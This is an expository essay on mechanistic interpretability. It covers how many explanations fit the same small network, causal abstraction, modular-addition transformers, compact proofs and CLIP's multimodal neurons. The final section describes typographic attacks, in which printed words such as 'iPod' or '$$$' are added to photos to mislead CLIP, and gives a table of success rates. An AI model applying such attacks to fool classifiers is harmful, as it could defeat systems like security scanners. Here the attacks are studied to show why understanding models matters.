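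The neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed three levels of analysis that make it easier to describe what she lacks. The computational level is what problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level is how it represents information and what steps it takes, and the implementation level is how physical parts carry out those steps. In the chip's adder, the problem is to add two numbers. The algorithm writes them in binary and adds them column by column, carrying a 1 when needed, so that 3 + 1 becomes 011 + 001 = 100. The gates and transistors are the implementation.

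Jonas and Kording knew everything at the implementation level and roughly what the overall behaviour was, but their analyses did not recover the algorithms. Researchers studying neural networks are in much the same position. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place matrix multiplication and computer hardware at the implementation level, and say that researchers know essentially everything there is to know formally about that level. The algorithmic level is also more promising for transfer. Another chip may build its adder from different transistors but still carry the 1, so someone who understands carrying can look for it there, whereas the first chip's wiring diagram would be of little use.

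Philosophers disagree about how much of the implementation a good mechanistic explanation should include. Carl Craver and David Kaplan, who defend mechanistic explanation, hold that only details relevant to the phenomenon count, and that relevance depends on exactly what contrast someone wants explained. Among the relevant details, they think more is better, other things being equal. They reject the view, which critics have sometimes attributed to mechanists, that every added detail improves an explanation. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel put more weight on abstraction, because leaving out detail can clarify how the organisation of the parts produces the behaviour.

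The two positions lead to similar conclusions about the adder. The carrying matters for explaining why the chip returns 4 and not 3, while the exact shape of each transistor does not. But the shapes may matter a great deal for explaining why one version of the chip is slower than another. Craver and Kaplan's standard seems right for judging a finished explanation, but it would not have helped much with the recordings, because the difficulty there was working out which details were relevant.

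### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

Even when a researcher finds an algorithm that fits, another may fit equally well. The simplest part of an adder shows this. When two bits are added with nothing carried in, the column's digit is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, a function called XOR. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small neural networks to compute XOR and counted the explanations that pass the usual tests of interpretability research. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

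One common strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in the network by removing everything outside it and checking whether what remained still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 that did. They then worked through each of these circuits layer by layer, looking for logic gates that matched each unit's activations, counting high values as 1 and low values as 0. The average circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, or 45,543 in total across all 85.

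The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. XOR is 1 when at least one input is 1 and the inputs are not both 1, so one possible algorithm computes "at least one" and "not both" and then combines them. To test whether certain units represent "not both", a researcher runs the network on the inputs 0 and 1, where "not both" is true, and saves those units' activations. She then runs it on 1 and 1, where "not both" is false, and copies the saved activations in. If "not both" becomes true while "at least one" stays true, the algorithm's output changes from 0 to 1, and the network's output should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on their main example, but after discarding redundant mappings between an algorithm and the network, they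 found 159 with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

A circuit from another of their XOR networks shows where some of the surplus comes from. It has 24 valid interpretations. In four of these, the labels on the earlier units are identical, and they make one unit, P, equal to 1 when the two inputs are the same and another, Q, equal to 1 when they differ. The four interpretations disagree only about what the output unit does with P and Q:

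| Interpretation of the output unit | P = 1, Q = 0 (inputs the same) | P = 0, Q = 1 (inputs differ) | P = 1, Q = 1 | P = 0, Q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| If P then Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q and not P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns never occur when the network runs normally, so its ordinary activations cannot show which interpretation is correct. An intervention that forced P and Q to the same value could distinguish all four interpretations.

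More of the surplus comes from describing every unit as either on or off. One first-layer unit in this circuit has its lowest value when both inputs are 1, its highest when both are 0, and one in between when they differ. A low cut-off makes the unit a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1), while a high cut-off makes it a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0). Both gates appear among the 24 interpretations. Keeping all three levels in the description would remove the need to choose between them.

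So not all of the 45,543 interpretations are serious candidates. But the 159 mappings had already passed an intervention test, so further interventions may still leave more than one explanation. In the network with the 24 interpretations, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth and found perfect mappings for four. Preferring the simplest explanation did not leave only one in their experiments either.

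As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute more logic functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final section alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

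Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. They also consider that the problem may not matter. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Similarly, someone who only needs to predict or control a network could use whichever explanation works. That is reasonable for many purposes, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know which steps the network takes.

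### Does each network have one explanation of its own?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a neural network that generalises to new data contains an explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of its internal computations on learned representations. They call the idealised version of this the "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. In practice, the intermediate values it predicts at each layer must closely match the network's activations. An explanation that matches just the final outputs has only behavioural faithfulness.

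Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for the ur-explanation by adapting the "no miracles" argument in the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. They apply it first to networks, which predict new data accurately, so their internal structure probably captures something real about the world. They then apply it to a researcher's explanation of a network. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer and its representations hold up under intervention, it is probably close to the ur-explanation. They conclude that ur-explanations exist and are unique.

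The argument gives some reason to trust a successful explanation, since it would be surprising if a thousand explanations all succeeded and every one was badly wrong, but it doesn't show that only one is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that predicting activations is a stricter test than assigning logic gates. That reply works for the first-layer unit with three levels, since neither on-off label predicts all of its values. But a stricter test requires the explanation to resemble the network more closely, and a full copy of the network would match perfectly without helping anyone understand it.

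They recognise this difficulty in the same paper, where they say that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on how she wants to use it. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept less precision than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe. There could be several good explanations for people to use even if there is only one ur-explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability fits less well with Elgin's account. It requires explanations to refer to real parts of the model, and they contrast these with explanations whose idealizations may not correspond to anything real. Some of Elgin's felicitous falsehoods would therefore not count as mechanistic explanations, even if they helped a person understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi may not disagree with Elgin about understanding, though, because they allow that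 other kinds of interpretability research can be valuable.

### Causal abstraction

The swap test is part of a more general theory called causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a complicated network. A researcher needs a map that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's. She can then change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network and check whether the two still agree. If they agree for every permitted change, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

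This test is demanding only if the map is limited. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a map of unlimited complexity can match any neural network perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated map could then recover the input from the activations and compute what the algorithm would do next, so the map would be doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

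Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on untrained language models. The models could not complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", but complicated maps still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that can. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The simplicity of the map may therefore be better evidence than the score alone, though Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

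Most researchers avoid the problem by using only linear maps, which can rotate, stretch and combine activations but not perform more elaborate calculations. They usually assume that networks store information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do contain such representations. If large models have them too, a linear map could miss them.

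Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some of them link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, a map could make it appear that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. More restricted maps, which only rotate the activations, failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that locating each of the algorithm's variables in the network requires assigning it a separate group of components, because agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the variable is represented.

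Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network carries out an algorithm, but a perfect score is less informative when the map has fewer limits. Researchers who report such a score should state what kind of map they used, and preferably whether the same kind also succeeds on an untrained network.

### Rival circuits and levels of description

Several papers from 2026 looked for multiple explanations in real language models, where nobody can list every circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for the same task in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and the search method returned circuits with different components. These circuits were interchangeable in that they performed the same function. A researcher who found one circuit for short sentences and another for long ones might wrongly conclude that the model had a special mechanism for each.

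*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers make when they look for a circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. This doesn't contradict the previous result, because that paper varied the inputs rather than the analysis. But if a company files a circuit with a regulator as its explanation of a model, the regulator needs to know whether another reasonable analysis would have produced a different circuit.

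*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) solved a smaller problem completely by testing every subset of each group of neurons that a researcher would normally report as responsible for an answer. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Non-uniqueness may therefore vary between answers from the same model, and a demonstration that uses only confident answers could make it look rarer than it is.

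In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers' assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition", a natural division into parts that is correct for every purpose. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without regarding only one level as real. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism and the result of another, the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different decompositions to suit different aims.

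Williams and colleagues apply this idea to sparse autoencoders, which may find one broad feature or split it into several narrow ones, depending on the settings. They suggest that both versions may be acceptable, just as a biologist may need to talk about birds for one purpose and finches for another. Many researchers instead treat the variation as a sign that they have not yet found the true features.

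This is a good answer when the explanations are at different levels. An engineer can describe the 6502 in terms of registers, gates or transistors, and each description helps explain the others. The answer is less convincing as a reply to Méloux and colleagues, who kept the behaviour and the type of simplification fixed so that differences of purpose or level would not account for the results. Suppose the output unit copies Q under one interpretation and reverses P under another. If a researcher forces P and Q to 1, the output should be 1 under the first interpretation and 0 under the second. At most one of them can be right about that intervention, whatever she wants the explanation for.

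## A transformer that adds modulo a prime

A network that computes XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit it. Addition gives researchers far more cases to check an explanation against. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They say they fully reverse-engineered the algorithm it learned, which makes this network the best candidate for one that is understood as a whole.

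Modular addition works like telling the time. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 20 gives 7. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the highest-scoring one. It has a single layer, in which four attention heads pass information to 512 units.

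Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The improvement suggests that the network had found a general method, since a memorised list would not cover pairs it had never seen.

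### Adding by rotation

The network places the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 2πka/p, where p is the modulus, and the network represents this angle by its cosine and sine. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are next to each other, as on a clock. At frequency 2, each step of one goes twice as far round. If A and B are the angles of the two inputs, the network can find the angle of their sum by multiplying cosines and sines:

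cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

It then compares this angle with the angle of each possible answer c and adds up the results over its frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine is never greater than 1. When p is prime, every term equals 1 for the correct answer and is less than 1 for all the others.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, with frequencies 1 and 2. The sum is 8, so the answer should be 1. At frequency 1, the inputs sit at 154.3° and 257.1°. These add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of the number 1. The scores are:

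- c = 1: 1 + 1 = 2
- c = 2: 0.62 − 0.22 = 0.40
- c = 3: −0.22 − 0.90 = −1.12

Of the remaining answers, 0 scores 0.40, 4 and 5 score −0.28, and 6 scores −1.12. The correct answer therefore scores 1.6 higher than the next best. This margin would be only 0.38 with frequency 1 alone, and 3.5 with frequencies 1, 2 and 3.

The network with modulus 113 uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Frequency 14 barely distinguishes the correct answer from one that is 8 away, because 14 × 8 is 112, just short of a full turn of 113, so its cosine for the wrong answer is 0.998. Frequency 35 contributes −0.990 for the same wrong answer, which lowers that answer's total substantially. At a distance of 16, frequency 35 also distinguishes poorly, with a cosine of 0.961, but frequency 52 contributes −0.65.

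### Evidence from the weights and from interventions

Nanda and colleagues began with the regular patterns they saw throughout the network and applied a Fourier transform, which shows how much of each frequency a pattern contains. The weights that represent the input numbers contained substantial amounts of only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights leading from the 512 units to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. With a separate weight for each frequency, the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores.

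A clear pattern may have nothing to do with how a system works, as with the transistors that seemed tuned to the brightness of a pixel. Nanda and colleagues therefore edited the network and measured its loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts the explanation left out were apparently doing slight harm. They also replaced the activations of 433 units with simple formulas in the cosines and sines of a single frequency. This raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy.

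In another test, they kept only the ten directions in the units' activations that the scores should depend on if the network uses this algorithm, and the loss halved. When they removed those ten directions instead, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. These results are more informative than the experiments that disabled single transistors, because the researchers could use the algorithm to predict which removals would raise the loss.

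The explanation still had gaps. The other 79 units fit a single-frequency formula less well. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) also points out that Nanda's team described the inputs and outputs of the 512 units without showing how the units turn one into the other. This omission was substantial because units add up their inputs and so have no direct way to multiply a cosine by a sine. Two of the attention heads produce such products, but each does so for only one frequency.

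Even a complete account of this network would cover a task that needs only one circuit, and Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual work. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classify work on modular arithmetic as a study of toy models, and they still say that people do not understand how neural networks work.

### Foreseeing results without running the network

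Someone who has followed the algorithm can pass de Regt's test for the finished network, because she can foresee much of what it will do without calculating exactly. She can tell that 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 should produce the same scores, because only the sum matters. Answers equally far above and below the correct one should score the same. If a researcher removes frequency 35, the scores of the answers 8 away from the correct one should rise, since that frequency was lowering them. The person with the microprocessor simulator had to run it every time to find out such things.

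She could not have predicted which frequencies the network would use. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. One used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. They also could not predict when grokking would happen. But both questions are about training, and a person can understand how a trained network works without being able to explain why it learned those frequencies.

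The explanation did help Nanda and colleagues find out whether grokking was really sudden. They went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network did with only its five final frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it depended more and more on the five frequencies, although it still did badly on new pairs. Its performance on new pairs jumped afterwards, while it was losing its memorised answers. Applying the explanation to a new question about the same system is a good example of wielding an understanding in Elgin's sense.

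*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricts a network's architecture so that it has less freedom to memorise, and uses the account to predict that the network will skip the long memorisation phase.

An explanation can pass de Regt's test and still be false, because people can find a theory easy to reason with even if the network does something else. So they also need a way to check the explanation against the network's weights.

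### Shorter proofs from better explanations

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld connects understanding with compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take up this idea in *Evaluating Explanations* and say that good explanations compress observations by using regularities. The algorithm does this well, since a formula with five frequencies replaces a table of 12,769 answers. But "it adds modulo 113" is even shorter and predicts nearly every answer, without explaining how the network computes them. Compression can therefore measure understanding of the network only if it covers more than the outputs.

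To build a compact proof, a researcher uses her explanation of a network to prove that the network, with its particular weights, reaches at least a certain accuracy. The proof's length is the amount of calculation needed to check it. If she cannot explain part of the network, she must either check that part by brute force, which makes the proof longer, or assume it behaves in the worst possible way, which lowers the accuracy she can guarantee.

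Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on a task simpler than addition in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Their transformers read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The single attention head gives larger numbers a greater share of its attention and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its share by about 3.4. The team trained 151 of these transformers from different random starts.

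The simplest proof runs a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs and takes no understanding at all. Knowing how the attention head combines information allows a shortcut. To show that the network handles the sequence 5, 12, 40, 7, it is enough to check sequences that combine the largest number, 40, and the last number, 7, with only 5s or only 12s. Further shortcuts treat much smaller numbers as a group and check parts of the network separately. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, including these:

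| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers and check parts separately | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Use rougher approximations for the attention and the direct path to the output | 2²¹ (2 million) | 28.3% |

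The first shortcut, which takes only a modest amount of understanding, makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. A proof's length is informative only alongside its guarantee, since a proof that a network is at least 0% accurate can be very short.

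All of these networks are about 99.9% accurate, so the lower guarantees do not show that the explanation is wrong. Part of the difficulty is noise. The head attends more to larger numbers because of the product of four matrices, and a simple description of that product is nearly exact. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined as badly as possible, the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a person may understand all the structure in a network and still be unable to prove much about its accuracy.

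The method is more convincing as a way to compare explanations. Among proofs that used the same simple description of attention, the guarantees tended to be better for networks that fitted the description more closely. This is evidence that proofs can measure how faithful an explanation is, as well as how often the outputs match. The proof strategies also worked on all 151 networks and on another 604 that took different quantities of numbers as input. The strategies transferred as a tool, since the general argument stayed the same but a computer had to repeat the calculation with each network's weights.

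Yip and colleagues used the approach to fill in the missing step in modular addition. They studied transformers with modulus 59 whose attention always weights the two input numbers equally. The attention heads therefore average the two points on each circle. The average points halfway between them, at half the sum of their angles, so the 512 units have to double the angle.

Yip's team found that the units do this by approximating an area. If s is the sum of the two input angles and t is the angle of a possible answer, then:

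∫ max(0, cos(s/2 + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − t)

where φ runs from −π to π. Apart from the factor of ⅔, the right-hand side is what the score needs. Each unit handles one value of φ and supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, and together the rectangles come close to the full area. No unit has to multiply a cosine by a sine. The weights support this, because a unit's output wave is shifted by almost exactly twice as much as its input wave, as the formula requires. The result held in another 150 transformers.

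Without the explanation, researchers could only tabulate the units' output on all 3,481 pairs of inputs, which is how earlier work established that the units double the angle. With it, Yip and colleagues could put an upper limit on the error in time proportional to the number of weights, without running every pair. They count such a limit as meaningful if it is less than 100% of the quantity being approximated, which is a low bar. The limit also applies only to the units' output, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

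Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because such proofs reward accuracy and simplicity together. But nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

### The clock and the pizza

The network that averages its inputs is also the first hard case for transfer. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares it with a transformer whose attention can vary, like the one Nanda's team studied. Both networks learned to add modulo 59 and placed the numbers on circles. Zhong's team call Nanda's algorithm the clock. They call the other one the pizza, because the average of two points falls inside the circle and the network has to determine which slice it is in.

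The average is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart round the circle. This adds a factor to the pizza's score that is missing from the clock's:

score(c) = Σₖ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

With p = 7 and frequencies 1 and 2, the clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 2 for both 3 + 5 and 4 + 4. The pizza algorithm also gives the correct answer 2 for 4 + 4, but only 0.85 for 3 + 5, where the best wrong answer gets 0.34. When two numbers are almost opposite each other on a frequency's circle, their average is near the centre, so that frequency adds little to the score.

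This weakness lets us apply de Regt's test. One of the circles in Zhong's pizza network has frequency 17. Since 17 × 26 is about seven and a half times 59, numbers that differ by 26 lie almost opposite each other on that circle, so a network left with only this circle should fail on such pairs. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza network got 32.8% of all pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The clock network got 100% with three.

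Someone who knew Nanda's result and found circles in the pizza network could easily have concluded that it was another clock. On a single circle, the clock formula explains about 75% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the pizza formula explains 99%. Someone who hadn't tried the pizza formula might have taken the 75% as support for the clock. The Fourier transform and the idea of looking for circles were useful on both networks, but Nanda's finding that the network uses the clock method did not transfer.

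Zhong and colleagues also found that networks switch sharply between the two algorithms as their width and the strength of their attention change. Some networks run several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others use neither algorithm. Yip and colleagues later noticed that the scores of supposed pizza networks are closer to a clock's than the pizza formula allows. The networks also make weak use of double each main frequency, which helps with the pairs that the pizza algorithm handles badly. The pizza algorithm is therefore an idealization that predicts where an isolated circle will fail but not every score in the full network.

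### Networks that learn to combine permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose members combine to give other members and where every combination can be undone. The ways of reordering a pack of cards, called permutations, form another, because one reordering followed by another is also a reordering. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, extends the work on addition to networks trained on other groups. The paper describes Fourier transforms as elegant but specific to modular addition, so the explanation had to change to cover permutations.

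They proposed that the networks represent each member of the group as a matrix and multiply the matrices. A rotation can be written as a matrix, so the clock is a special case. If they were right, someone who understood the clock could go from numbers to permutations by replacing the rotations with other matrices.

In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and came to a different conclusion. They found circuits based on cosets, equal-sized blocks that divide up a group. For instance, the six orders of three cards divide into three cosets of two, according to which card is on top. Other cosets group the orders by the bottom card. If some units indicate the top card and others the bottom card, together they determine the order, so the network doesn't need to multiply matrices.

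Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that Wu and colleagues noticed that the two accounts appeared to be valid explanations of the same model but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. The XOR networks raised the same problem, which here appears in careful research done for its own sake. Compact proofs might help, since researchers could turn both accounts into proofs about the same weights and compare the guarantees. If the guarantees were equally good, though, the dispute would remain.

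The dispute also makes successful transfer weaker evidence of understanding than it appears. An explanation of how a network adds numbers may extend to permutations in theory even if the network trained on permutations works differently.

### One description for all of them

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same more abstract algorithm, which they base on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says that a number's remainders can be enough to identify it. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

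Each list is a coset. The numbers modulo a prime can't be divided this way, so McCracken's team introduced approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. With modulus 113 and frequency 14, a step of 8 almost completes a turn, so 97, 105, 0, 8 and 16 lie side by side. A unit can respond strongly to all five and only weakly to numbers on the far side of the circle. This response narrows down the answer, and units with other frequencies narrow it further until one number stands out.

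The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. By McCracken's formula, with modulus 113, four random frequencies give the correct answer at least an even chance of beating every other answer by 0.4. With a modulus a hundred times larger, eight would be enough for a lead of 0.8. McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and plainer networks without attention, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. In many settings, they could also replace units with simple waves without losing accuracy, although the later layers of deeper transformers required more complicated waves. With modulus 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to use frequencies that matched those cosets.

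These results make it unlikely that the description is so loose that it would fit anything, but the clock and the pizza are still different. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. In Marr's terms, they have moved up from the steps of each network towards something the networks share. Someone who knows only the shared description can expect to find waves and overlapping groups of numbers in a new network, but to predict whether it will fail on inputs from opposite sides of a circle, she also needs to know how it combines its inputs.

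The claim about other groups is also a conjecture. McCracken and colleagues connect their approximate cosets with Stander's result on permutations, and suggest that networks trained on any group will use something similar. They have not tested groups that fall between these two cases. They also do not know why networks with one hidden layer use every available frequency when they receive each number as a bare label, but only a few when they can learn how to represent the numbers. They say such networks may be learning something that everyone has missed.

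Modular multiplication shows that a tool that works on one task can easily mislead researchers on another. Earlier studies applied the ordinary Fourier transform to networks that multiply and found a mixture of all the frequencies, which suggested that multiplication needed a different and less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mixture came from using a transform suited to addition.

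The remedy is to replace each number with its discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. With modulus 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of some power of 3, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm. The numbers 3 and 4 are the remainders of 3¹ and 3⁴, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 3 × 4 = 12. When *The Discrete-Log Clock* analyses a transformer that multiplies modulo 113 in this way, a few frequencies stand out and the units fall into clear groups, as they do in the networks that add. The transform for addition had hidden this structure, and finding it required understanding why that transform worked for addition well enough to know what to change.

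## An image model misled by written labels

Researchers knew how to add modulo 113 before they looked inside the networks that do it, but nobody could say in advance what a full explanation of CLIP would contain. OpenAI announced this image model in January 2021, and it can sort pictures into almost any categories a user types in. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes how CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod because a handwritten note on it read "iPod". This mistake has since become an argument for understanding the whole system.

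### How CLIP matches pictures with words

CLIP has a vision side, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a language side, which does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained them together on pictures from the internet and the text that came with them. Training raised the score of each picture with its own text and lowered its score with other texts. If v is the picture's list and t is the text's list, the score is:

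score = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

Here v · t is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |v| and |t| are the lengths of v and t as vectors. To classify a picture, a user types several descriptions and picks the one with the highest score.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, the first for fruit and the second for gadgets, so that "an apple" is (1, 0) and "an iPod" is (0, 1). A picture of a plain apple might be (0.96, 0.28), which scores 0.96 as an apple and 0.28 as an iPod. If a note on the apple changes the picture's list to (0.6, 0.8), "an iPod" scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. The real lists are much longer, and nobody assigns meanings to the numbers beforehand.

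This training doesn't require the vision side to distinguish objects from written words. Captions often repeat a word in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign, so learning to read probably helped CLIP pick the right caption.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied several CLIP models, mainly a mid-sized one. Near the end of its vision side, they found units, called neurons, that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". In 2005, neuroscientists reported a similar neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Of the 50 CLIP neurons the team sampled, 76% had a clear meaning, 18% had several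 unrelated meanings and 6% had none that the team could identify.

Another neuron responds to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and "$". If written dollar signs activate the same neuron as a piggy bank, then writing them across a photograph of a dog should push CLIP towards the answer "piggy bank". To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues printed words at eight fixed places on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They fed the output of CLIP's vision side to a simple classifier for ImageNet's categories, and counted a success only if the answer changed to the target:

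| Printed text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The classifier got 74.2% of the photographs right when they had no printed text on them. It gave one photograph of a chihuahua a 17.5% probability of being "Chihuahua", its top category. When the word "pizza" was added to the photograph eight times, the probability of "pizza" was 83.7% and that of "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%.

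Goh's team found the texts for "piggy bank", "waste container" and "Siamese cat" by looking through the neurons. They found six others, including "pizza", "rifle" and "iPod", by trying short category names one after another, which required no knowledge of any neuron.

### The argument for holistic explanation

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, use CLIP to criticise most research on explainable AI. They call the strategy of this research divide-and-conquer, because researchers develop separate methods for separate situations. For example, one kind of method identifies what change to a rejected loan application would have led to approval. Another could mark the paper note as the part of the picture that led CLIP to answer "iPod", but this would not explain why CLIP relied on the note and not the apple.

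Kästner and Crook add that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed the problem, and that testers can't try every picture. They imagine an airport weapons scanner with a similar weakness. Once researchers knew that some neurons respond to both things and words, they could easily explain what CLIP did with labelled objects and predict what it would do with others. Kästner and Crook conclude that safety requires holistic explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained model. Someone who understood such an explanation would come close to whole-system grasp.

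Kästner and Crook distinguish "holistic" from "global". In explainable AI, a local method concerns one output and a global method concerns the whole model. For example, a partial dependence plot is a global method that might show how a loan model's average prediction rises with an applicant's income. The plot summarises the model's behaviour across all applicants but shows almost nothing about how the model computes its answers. Kästner and Crook allow that an ideal global method could deliver a holistic explanation, but say that no existing method comes close.

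The discovery about the piggy-bank neuron applies to many pictures and concerns only one part of the model's inner workings, so it is neither local, global nor holistic in these senses.

### What the neurons predicted

The actual order of events supports Kästner and Crook's argument better than the order they give. They write as if researchers first found that labels fooled CLIP and then found the neurons. According to the credits in Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed the attacks after the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify pictures. Looking inside the model therefore led to a new prediction that proved correct.

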